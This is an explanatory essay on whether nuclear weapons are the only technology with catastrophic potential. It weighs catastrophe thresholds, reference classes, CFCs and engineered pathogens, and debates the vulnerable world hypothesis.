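# Near-miss technologies and whether nuclear weapons are the only technology with catastrophic potential

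## What catastrophic potential means and why nuclear weapons set the standard

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within about a decade. Many people who write about technological risk think they are the only example. This claim matters mostly for what it implies about new inventions. If only one of the very many things people have invented could have caused a catastrophe on this scale, we should start by assuming that the next invention is unlikely to be that dangerous, and anyone who fears it needs strong evidence. If several could have, and some of those looked harmless when they came into use, we should start with a higher estimate of the danger and be less reassured when an invention has done no harm so far.

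Other candidates include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans; research that makes pathogens more dangerous; and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those of all known life. Whether any of them belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons is largely a question for chemists and biologists, but some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words to mean different things.

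### Where to put the threshold

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could end humanity, finds no single precise definition of a global catastrophe. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds work on such risks, uses a conventional threshold of 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later defined "civilisational devastation" as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

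The influenza of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of everyone alive. Estimates for a large nuclear war come only from models. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. In their estimates, most of the deaths result from nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect less soot and a milder outcome.

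| Threshold | 1918 influenza | US–Russian nuclear war, on the estimate of over 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | Meets it | Meets it |
| 10% of world population | Falls short | Meets it |
| 15% of world population, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade | Falls short | Meets it |
| Human extinction | Falls short | Probably falls short |

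The claim that only nuclear weapons have catastrophic potential is false at the lowest threshold for catastrophe, since armies killed more than 10 million people in each world war almost entirely with conventional arms. It also fails if the threshold is extinction, because ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so nuclear weapons themselves would not qualify. The claim is therefore only worth debating for thresholds between these two.

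The 10% threshold is still very high. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) describes a loss of that size as something the present generation has never experienced directly. Bostrom calculates that 15% is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, each taken as a share of the population. The three therefore add up to less than 7.5%, and would have fallen short of the 10% threshold even if they had all happened in the same decade.

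Current arguments about artificial intelligence are similarly imprecise. People in the field quote a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes, and comparing either number with the record of past technologies requires knowing which outcome it refers to.

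### Having the potential, coming close, causing the event

A technology has catastrophic potential if some plausible course of its use or spread would lead to a global catastrophe, whether or not one has happened. The world's nuclear arsenals have this potential even when no leader is thinking of using them.

A technology's catastrophic potential is separate from how close it has come to causing a catastrophe. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy afterwards put the chance of nuclear war at "between one in three and even", as quoted by HuffPost in 2016. Bostrom cites one estimate, drawn from a dataset of near-miss incidents, that the two powers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, both prominent scholars of international security, thought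 the probability of such a war was low all along. Their argument is about how leaders behave, and they could make it without doubting what the weapons would do to a city.

The examples of such a catastrophe actually happening come from disease. The Black Death may have killed nearly one in six people on Earth, and no technology has killed a comparable share within a decade. Bostrom finds no human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, except possibly in local cases such as Easter Island, where the inhabitants may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. He does think that European ships and weapons amounted to a civilisation-destroying invention for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that epidemics brought by the colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population. This is probably the closest history has come to a technological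 global catastrophe, though the deaths were spread over generations and the ships only carried the diseases that caused them.

People often confuse these three ideas, usually by going from "it never happened" to "it never could have". That reasoning would also rule out nuclear weapons, which have not caused a global catastrophe either. Nearly everybody who calls nuclear weapons unique does so because of what they could do. A fair comparison applies the same test to the other candidates, so it asks what CFCs could have done and sets aside for now that they didn't do it.

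A near-miss technology is one that caused no catastrophe but may have had catastrophic potential that nobody recognised at first. People make and sell it for years before someone works out the harm it could lead to. CFCs are the leading candidate. The definition includes "may" because how bad things would have become is often disputed. Near-miss technologies differ from near-miss incidents like the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments knew of the danger and narrowly avoided it (or, if Waltz and Mueller are right, avoided it comfortably).

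### Why the bomb is the standard case

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction uses nuclear weapons as a standard for judging future weapons. A UN commission wrote the definition in 1948, three years after Hiroshima. It covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs quotes it in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

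The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and within months physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939. The United States then spent more than $20 billion (in 2023 dollars) on the Manhattan Project, and in August 1945 it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

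Some well-informed people doubted that the bomb would work even late in its development. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the war, said "the bomb will never go off" and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Nielsen argues that the idea really was absurd without the new physics, and that a few decades earlier almost nobody had suspected such destruction was possible. "Plausible", in the definition of catastrophic potential, therefore has to mean plausible given what is known now, because nuclear weapons themselves would not qualify based on what people knew in 1900.

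The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s but are still large. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or aircraft. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable stockpile. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts that stockpile about 130 warheads above the previous year's. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse in the coming years.

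Nuclear weapons differ from the other candidates partly in speed. A full exchange would destroy its targets within hours, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert. Their use is also deliberate, because somebody has to give or carry out an order, whereas other technologies can cause harm as a side effect of something useful, such as refrigeration. More than one person may be able to order a launch. Bostrom mentions Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for a good part of the Cold War the authority to launch reached several rungs down the American chain of command, and adds that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The effect of nuclear weapons was also visible from the first day, so after Hiroshima no government needed scientists to confirm that they worked.

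The remaining features concern supply. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very difficult and expensive to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom thinks this was a matter of luck. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb from common materials, and even in his optimistic version, people abandon the cities.

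The definition of catastrophic potential includes none of these features. Speed, intent and visibility made the danger of nuclear weapons easy to recognise, while scarce materials and a short list of owners made it easier to contain. A substance made from common materials and owned by millions of people could have the same potential, even if it did its damage slowly, invisibly and by accident. Other technologies probably don't resemble the bomb, but that is weak evidence about whether any of them could have killed a tenth of humanity.

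Nuclear weapons' place above the 10% line also rests less on direct observation than their reputation suggests. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards nuclear winter as the most credible way for the harm to become global, but the evidence for it comes from models that research teams disagree about. That makes it hard to dismiss another technology merely because the evidence for its worst case comes from a model, though it is no reason to doubt that nuclear weapons qualify.

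### Reference classes and base rates

Judging a new technology by past ones follows the same reasoning an insurer uses for a new customer. An insurer cannot know whether a particular driver will crash next year, so it looks at similar drivers, such as everyone in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class. If 40 out of every 1,000 of them crashed last year, the base rate is 4%, which is a sensible first guess for the new customer. The insurer can improve this guess by narrowing the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. But each narrowing leaves fewer drivers to count, and a rate based on only three drivers is almost useless.

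Forecasters also use the method outside insurance. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites research in which the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case.

The weak point is the choice of reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that there is never one clearly correct class and that in practice analysts choose by intuition. The choice matters less when the process behind the new event closely resembles the process behind past ones. For coin tosses, the resemblance is nearly perfect. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by about a fifth between datasets, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Before 2015 no country had left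 the euro, so a Greek exit could seem unprecedented, or it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each description gives a different set of past cases and a different base rate.

Past technologies are at the difficult end of this range. One could count all inventions, or only those that looked threatening when they appeared. Freitas-Groff tries the class of "threatening inventions" and acknowledges that membership in it is subjective. He also considers the objection that the exercise becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the class it prefers. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. That seems a fair account of what a count of past technologies can offer. The result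 also depends on what is counted. No technology has caused a global catastrophe, but at least one has had the potential to, and people disagree about how many others have.

The candidates also differ in kind. Nuclear weapons are weapons, while CFCs were an industrial product that did damage through ordinary use by people who meant no harm. Pathogen enhancement is a research practice, and the danger is that something might escape from particular experiments or that someone might misuse the results. The lead in car exhaust was a by-product. Bostrom makes a related distinction, sorting technological dangers by who would have to act, and how, for harm to result. Some involve a malicious individual, some involve rival states with a reason to strike first, and others involve responsible people with no ill will who go ahead after an ordinary amount of checking.

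These differences affect the count. When a weapon goes unused for eighty years, that is evidence about deterrence, leaders and perhaps luck. A gas may have turned out not to ruin the atmosphere because of its chemistry, or because someone noticed the danger in time and governments acted. Since different processes produced these outcomes, they can't be added together as repeated draws of "technologies that did not cause a catastrophe". The unit is also unclear, because nuclear weapons can count as one technology or as nine national arsenals, and pathogen enhancement as a single practice or as every separate experiment that carried a risk.

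## The case that nuclear weapons stand alone

James A. Lewis, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls nuclear weapons "the only technology ever built that has the potential for existential catastrophe" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He seems to use "existential" more loosely than "extinction". His example is a Cold War exchange of thousands of warheads, which he thinks would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies. The world had about 4 billion people in the mid-1970s, so 400 million deaths would have met the 10% threshold.

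Jacobsen (2024) makes a narrower claim in *Nuclear war happens in seconds and minutes, not days and weeks*. Drawing on interviews with dozens of military and civilian experts, she writes that nuclear war is the only scenario, apart from an asteroid strike, that could end civilisation within hours. This claim is about speed, so it does not rule out a technology that could do the same damage over five years, which would still be a global catastrophe.

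Arms-control specialists have mostly compared nuclear weapons with other weapons. The UN definition of 1948 put atomic, chemical and biological weapons in one category. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (1998) argued that this was a mistake because they differ too much in lethality, military use and how well people can defend against them. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, agreed, and called nuclear weapons the ones "most likely to cause massive destruction". This ranks them first but leaves open whether anything else could cause destruction on that scale.

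None of these authors sets out the whole argument, so a full version has to draw on several people, including some who would reject its conclusion.

### From a clean record to a rare danger

The argument begins with the historical record: people have adopted thousands of technologies, and none has by itself killed a tenth of humanity. Freitas-Groff gives a formula for estimating risk from such a record. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared without causing extinction, the chance that the next one will cause it is 1/(2*n* + 2) under his formula, which is 5% for nine inventions and about 0.6% for eighty.

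People who see nuclear weapons as the only technology with catastrophic potential have to explain why we should still worry about them after eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe, but not about refrigerators or fertiliser, which have a similar record. They argue that only nuclear weapons combine scale, speed and intent.

Panofsky writes that nuclear explosives can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million. A one-megaton warhead detonated over a large city would leave little standing or alive within five miles. Lewis adds that an existential effect would take many hundreds of bombs, and that dismantling arsenals has therefore reduced the risk. On his account, the potential belongs to a large arsenal, not a single bomb. The other candidates should also be judged by their widespread use, since it would be unfair to compare one spray can of an industrial gas with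 thousands of warheads.

Jacobsen reports that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to travel between continents and that nobody can recall it. American policy allows the president to launch on warning, before any incoming warhead has landed, and without anyone's permission. General Robert Kehler, who once led US Strategic Command, told her that if a nuclear war began, "the world could end in the next couple of hours".

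Intent matters because an enemy, unlike a pollutant, adapts to the defences against it. Panofsky expects an attacker to answer any missile defence with decoys, manoeuvring warheads or a bomb smuggled across the border, and to do so more cheaply than the defender can respond.

Biological weapons are the other obvious candidate, since people would also use them deliberately. Panofsky accepts that, weight for weight, they could in principle be about as lethal as nuclear weapons. But he calls their potential "undemonstrated and inherently uncertain", because their effects depend on the weather and other local conditions and take days to appear. Cirincione thinks prompt inoculation and quarantine could limit the number of victims. Gert Harigel of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Slate, says some protection is possible against chemical and biological weapons but none against nuclear ones.

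This is a good case for ranking nuclear weapons first, but a weak one for saying that biological weapons lack catastrophic potential. If that potential is uncertain, it is hard to rule out. Panofsky warns that a vaccine helps only if the defenders know which agent and strain to expect, and that biotechnology keeps adding new ones. His example of a vaccination campaign is the one against anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person. A contagious disease would raise different problems.

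### Schelling's objection

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling denied that nuclear weapons gave humanity a new capacity for mass killing. He pointed out that Japan was defenceless by August 1945. He thought the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, and could have done the same in many other populous parts of the world. The killing would have been slow and gruesome, but he thought the United States could have afforded it.

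The uniqueness claim largely survives this, even though it means conventional arms had the capacity as well. Schelling writes that it didn't happen because the Americans had no reason to do it, and that even with a reason they would not have kept at it once the fury of the war had passed. Catastrophic potential requires a *plausible* course of events, and it was not plausible that a victorious army would spend years killing methodically.

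Nuclear weapons made a prolonged campaign unnecessary because they could fit a catastrophic war, in Schelling's phrase, "within the span of time that a man can stay awake". Missiles can also destroy a country whose forces are still intact, whereas an army with bayonets had to defeat the enemy's troops before it could reach the population.

Schelling's reasoning explains why speed matters even though the definition of a global catastrophe allows about a decade. Speed makes mass killing plausible because nobody has to keep choosing it. But harm can also occur without repeated choices in other ways. The makers of a product that does damage by accident never have to choose the damage, and a contagious organism spreads without further decisions by whoever released it.

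### Slow harm and the chance to correct it

Defenders of the uniqueness claim reply that accidental harms usually leave time for correction, while a nuclear war would not. This is probably the most important part of their case. Accidental harms tend to start small. A few people get hurt, somebody traces the cause, and a government or company changes the product long before a tenth of humanity is at risk.

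Panofsky compares nuclear attack with the bombing of London, where British defences shot down only about one in ten of the attacking aircraft on each raid. After ten raids, a German unit had shrunk to about a third of its original size (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and London was badly damaged but still standing. This weak defence was good enough because the attackers had to keep coming back. It would have been useless against large thermonuclear warheads, because a single one getting through would have destroyed most of the city.

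*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides the best peacetime evidence, which it draws from older industries. Competition pushed safety standards down for a time in American steamboat travel, mining, meatpacking and garment making, and in early aviation. Companies cut corners because others bore the cost of accidents and customers could not easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race to the bottom ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. They also contrast nuclear weapons, which states raced to build, with nuclear power, whose safety problems fell on people living near the plants. Opposition from those people severely held back the industry in many countries.

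These cases show that regulation can work after a slow start. They are less informative about catastrophes, because none of these industries could have killed a tenth of humanity, even if it had never been regulated. The harm was also easy to trace. When a boiler burst and killed passengers, the cause of their deaths was obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a harder case, social media's recommendation algorithms. Critics blame these algorithms for many ills, but researchers still disagree about their effects, and regulators have been slow to act.

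Having time to act doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Schelling notes that the governments fighting the First World War could have stopped at any point after the Battle of the Marne, in the war's second month. They kept fighting for years, despite having time to think about their aims and count their dead.

A slow harm can be corrected only if somebody notices it and identifies the cause, and those in charge agree to act, early enough to stop the damage before it becomes catastrophic. Even after they act, the damage can continue for a long time if the substance stays in the environment for decades. A slow harm may therefore leave less room for correction than it seems to, since much of the later damage may already be unavoidable by the time the harm is obvious.

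### The strong form and the weak form

The claim that nuclear weapons are unique comes in two forms. The strong form is that no other technology has ever had catastrophic potential. The weak form is that others may have had it in theory, but ordinary science and regulation were always going to catch the problem in time.

If the strong form is true, a new invention is unlikely to cause this kind of disaster even if nobody examines it. Under the weak form, its safety depends on people continuing to look for problems and on governments listening to them. The weak form therefore supports funding atmospheric chemists and public health agencies more than it supports complacency.

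Lewis holds the strong form, but Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the weak one. They call the risk of bioweapons real, cite with approval the complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and leave military AI out of their analysis. They treat nuclear war as a special kind of risk, but for a different reason. They call a risk "speculative" if we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because we are uncertain mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to change that.

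In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons as their example of an "abnormal" technology. Controlling these weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has been feasible partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that societies handled other technological harms mainly through resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from damage. When self-spreading programs began to disrupt the early internet, companies and programmers responded with better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without anyone restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

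Even the weak form, "always going to catch them", is a more confident prediction about institutions than Kapoor and Narayanan make. They complain that the US government is bad at normal policymaking. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which they wrote to clear up misreadings of their essay, warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and asks institutions to respond nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. More accurately, they believe that ordinary institutions can cope if people invest in them.

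Both forms conclude that anyone who says a new technology could be catastrophic needs special evidence. Lewis supports this with a list of past panics, including predictions of mass famine, overpopulation and peak oil. Hardly any of them concerned the destructive power of an invention, so they are better evidence about forecasts of scarcity than about technology. Kapoor and Narayanan give a better reason, which is that restricting people's freedom because of harm that hasn't happened yet requires a stronger justification than responding to harm that has. AI and Faith publishes a related argument that comparing AI with nuclear weapons fails because "we know exactly why nuclear weapons pose an existential threat".

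This demand seems fair if a worked-out mechanism would satisfy it, but requiring a demonstration would have meant dismissing even Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt.

### What would refute each form

One other technology with catastrophic potential would refute the strong form of the claim, however many inventions turned out to be harmless. Lewis's version is slightly harder to refute because he says "ever built", which excludes mirror bacteria and other hypothetical technologies.

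The strong form would also be false if nuclear weapons themselves did not qualify. If the milder models of nuclear winter are right, a war fought with today's smaller arsenals might fall short of the 10% threshold.

Someone who accepts a counterexample can still defend the weak form. This is legitimate, but it changes the question from what the technology could have done to how people found out about it. A lucky discovery alone does not refute the weak form, because another researcher might have made the same discovery a year later. The critic has to show that the next likely discovery would have come too late, given the time needed to act on it and for the damage to stop. Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence will usually make the weak form more or less believable without settling it.

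The weak form would also be less plausible if regulators had good evidence of a serious danger and ignored it for years, or if a hazard spread faster than any government could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI regulation might fail if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not step in until too late, but in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly and their willingness to give speculative risks a lower priority. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology need not be continuous with earlier ones just because its effects arrive gradually at first.

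## The case that other technologies came close and luck decided

The absence of a catastrophe so far is reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by now. Bostrom doubts that it would have. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that ruins its inventors' own civilisation, either always or "by default". He attributes this to luck rather than wise policy, and points out that a ball can't be put back once it has been drawn.

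A black ball is much worse than a technology with catastrophic potential. Nuclear weapons could kill a tenth of humanity but don't do so by default, so Bostrom counts them as grey balls. He could accept Lewis's claim that they are the only catastrophic technology so far and still disagree with him about why the record is so good.

### If the bomb had been easy to make

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials and that Szilard realised this in 1933. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had kept quiet, somebody else would have made the same discovery. The American government might have banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, but the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked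 it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would have been almost impossible, and few people would have supported it until several cities had been destroyed.

The materials for a bomb are scarce and expensive, but nobody knew that in 1933. Physicists learned it from the same research that would have revealed an easy way to make a bomb if there had been one.

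The physics of nuclear weapons was fixed all along, so the thought experiment does not show that they were ever close to being easy to make. It therefore does not supply a second technology with catastrophic potential, and it leaves the strong form of the uniqueness claim intact. It does more to weaken the idea that the clean record reflects good judgement, because nobody's judgement made nuclear weapons hard to build.

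### The hypothesis and its four types

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

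- States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act for money, status or convenience, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

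Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because much stronger policing and global governance might contain the danger. Bostrom does not say whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, which includes the "easy nukes" scenario, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction and can't be deterred, would be enough to cause devastation. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which today would mean over 8,000 people. Even halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take thousands of them or just one.

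A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful states a reason to use destructive power they already have. Many strategists believe the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, once each superpower could absorb an attack and still strike back, largely from submarines the other side couldn't find. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and whoever struck first would survive. This may be less hypothetical than it sounds. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were".

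In Type-2b cases, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, as ours would. He concedes that civilisation could probably never have arisen in such a sensitive climate, and suggests CFCs as a more realistic variant. They are strong greenhouse gases that also destroy ozone, and industry might have found uses for them on a far greater scale. He also guesses that saving less than 1% of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into an action that would be ruinous if that many people took it.

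A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that responsible people would choose to use. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But in 1954, American scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that they made their mistake in calculating Castle Bravo's yield and not in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite.

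CFCs resembled a Type-0 danger while nobody knew about the damage they caused. Once chemists had identified it, CFCs became a Type-2b problem, because producers and customers still had reasons to keep making and buying them. More caution or research could have helped at the first stage, but the second needed an agreement to stop.

### Dangers that look absurd beforehand

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum. A friendly world could still contain a technology with catastrophic potential, such as one with a one-in-ten chance of killing a tenth of humanity, because that technology would not make the end of civilisation near-inevitable.

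Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, and now doubts it. His main reason is that a dangerous possibility can look absurd until someone discovers the science behind it, as the atomic bomb did to Admiral Leahy. Lord Rutherford is an even better example, because many people now consider him the father of nuclear physics, and he dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". According to Bostrom, Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 on a walk he took in annoyance after reading about Rutherford's dismissal.

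Nielsen also imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary fires, but the sand would burn fiercely if anyone managed to light it. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to expect one until they understood a good deal of chemistry. By then, it would be trivial to start one that consumed everything in its path. He has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example only has to show that people can miss a danger because they don't yet know the relevant science.

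Nielsen argues that such a process may be possible though it has never happened by chance, because chance explores only a minute fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, even over billions of years. People who understand what they are looking for, Nielsen adds, can search deliberately.

His argument is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because it sounds ridiculous, but most ideas that sound ridiculous are wrong, so it isn't evidence that any particular danger exists. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, and suspects that people's views on it depend a lot on their training. Unlike most economists, physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing results many times.

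### Whether invention is random

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look essentially random. Engineers build on what already exists, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies, mark the dangerous ones and avoid inventing them. Similarly, a mechanic can fix a car that looks hopelessly complicated to its owner because he has a rough picture of how the parts fit together.

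Bostrom had already made some of these corrections to the metaphor. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once. With such clues, people could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development.

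A map would still have gaps where the science is missing. One drawn in 1930 could not have shown nuclear fission, which chemists discovered eight years later. Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by pointing out that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone map a branch of science that nobody knows about. His proposal is more promising for dangers that scientists can already describe, such as mirror bacteria.

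### Inventions that make other inventions safer

How dangerous a technology is also depends on what else exists. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and safety laws. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this idea to defend rapid progress. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, as an engineered disease might have a vaccine, the outcome depends on which comes first. The essay therefore recommends developing many technologies at once, since a danger and its antidote may then arrive together.

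A simple calculation suggests this advantage is modest. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one danger and one antidote. If people draw the balls one at a time, the danger comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, this still happens about 45% of the time. Drawing in handfuls helps a lot only when each handful is a large share of the urn.

The essay's argument for speed is stronger. If the antidote would arrive twenty years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research cuts the wait to ten. But this makes people safer only if everything else the defence depends on speeds up too, including manufacturing and sometimes treaties.

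*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simple model to support the case for faster science. Large organisations get new capabilities first and can use them for defence, while small groups get them *T* years later. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* per year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is (*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*, where *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces each kind. If *s* equals *o* and the lag is 20 years, annual growth of 2% gives a ratio of about 1.5, and growth of 4% gives about 2.2. If artificial intelligence gave small groups every new capability immediately, the ratio would fall to *s*/*o*, and faster science would no longer improve it.

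The model applies only to attackers who are weaker than the defenders, so it leaves out rival superpowers and large companies whose newest products do harm by accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a broader reason for pessimism about relying on defensive technology: the defences would have to work well enough in every relevant domain. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons at all. And the danger of a near-miss technology is usually unrecognised, so nobody sets out to develop a defence against it.

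### Luck and skill

Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove. Part of the difficulty is that Bostrom uses the word in two senses. Humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make, a fact of nature that no skill could have changed. It may also have been lucky in how events turned out, such as crises that ended peacefully, though skill could have played a part in those.

Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that although technology has greatly increased the power of individuals over the past four centuries, violence between people has declined and most people are much safer than their ancestors were. He takes seriously a common explanation, that better norms and institutions have more than made up for the added danger, and thinks of safety as something a society can supply well or badly. But societies had plenty of practice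 with everyday violence and could learn from their failures, whereas they get little practice with catastrophes. Nielsen himself expects that someone will eventually discover simple recipes for causing a catastrophe, perhaps including some that no defence could stop.

If skill reduced the harm from a technology, there should be evidence that somebody identified the danger and people changed what they were doing in response. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out CFCs, looks like a clear example, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that it worked. Even so, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen thought humanity had been lucky that industry relied on chlorine and not bromine. Szilard's real attempt to keep fission research secret was less successful. He persuaded some physicists not to publish, but others wanted their work in print or believed that science should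 be open.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe warn against relying on skill to appear when it is needed. The superpowers lived with the threat of annihilation for decades and have still only partly disarmed. That may understate how far their arsenals have shrunk, but the reduction took forty years, and a new danger might not allow that long. How much time people have to apply their skill is often a matter of luck.

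### Four points of disagreement

People who think nuclear weapons are unique and people who think other technologies came close disagree mainly about whether those other technologies could have caused a catastrophe. If ozone loss or an engineered disease would have killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity even in a plausible bad case, the strong form of the claim that nuclear weapons are unique holds. Bostrom's paper cannot settle this, because its worst cases are imaginary variants of real technologies. That requires estimates of what the actual gases and organisms could have done.

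They also disagree about whether humanity escaped through luck or skill. Someone can believe that CFCs had catastrophic potential and still hold the weak form of the uniqueness claim, because they trust ordinary science and regulation to catch the next such problem. Bostrom would say they are counting on more good luck.

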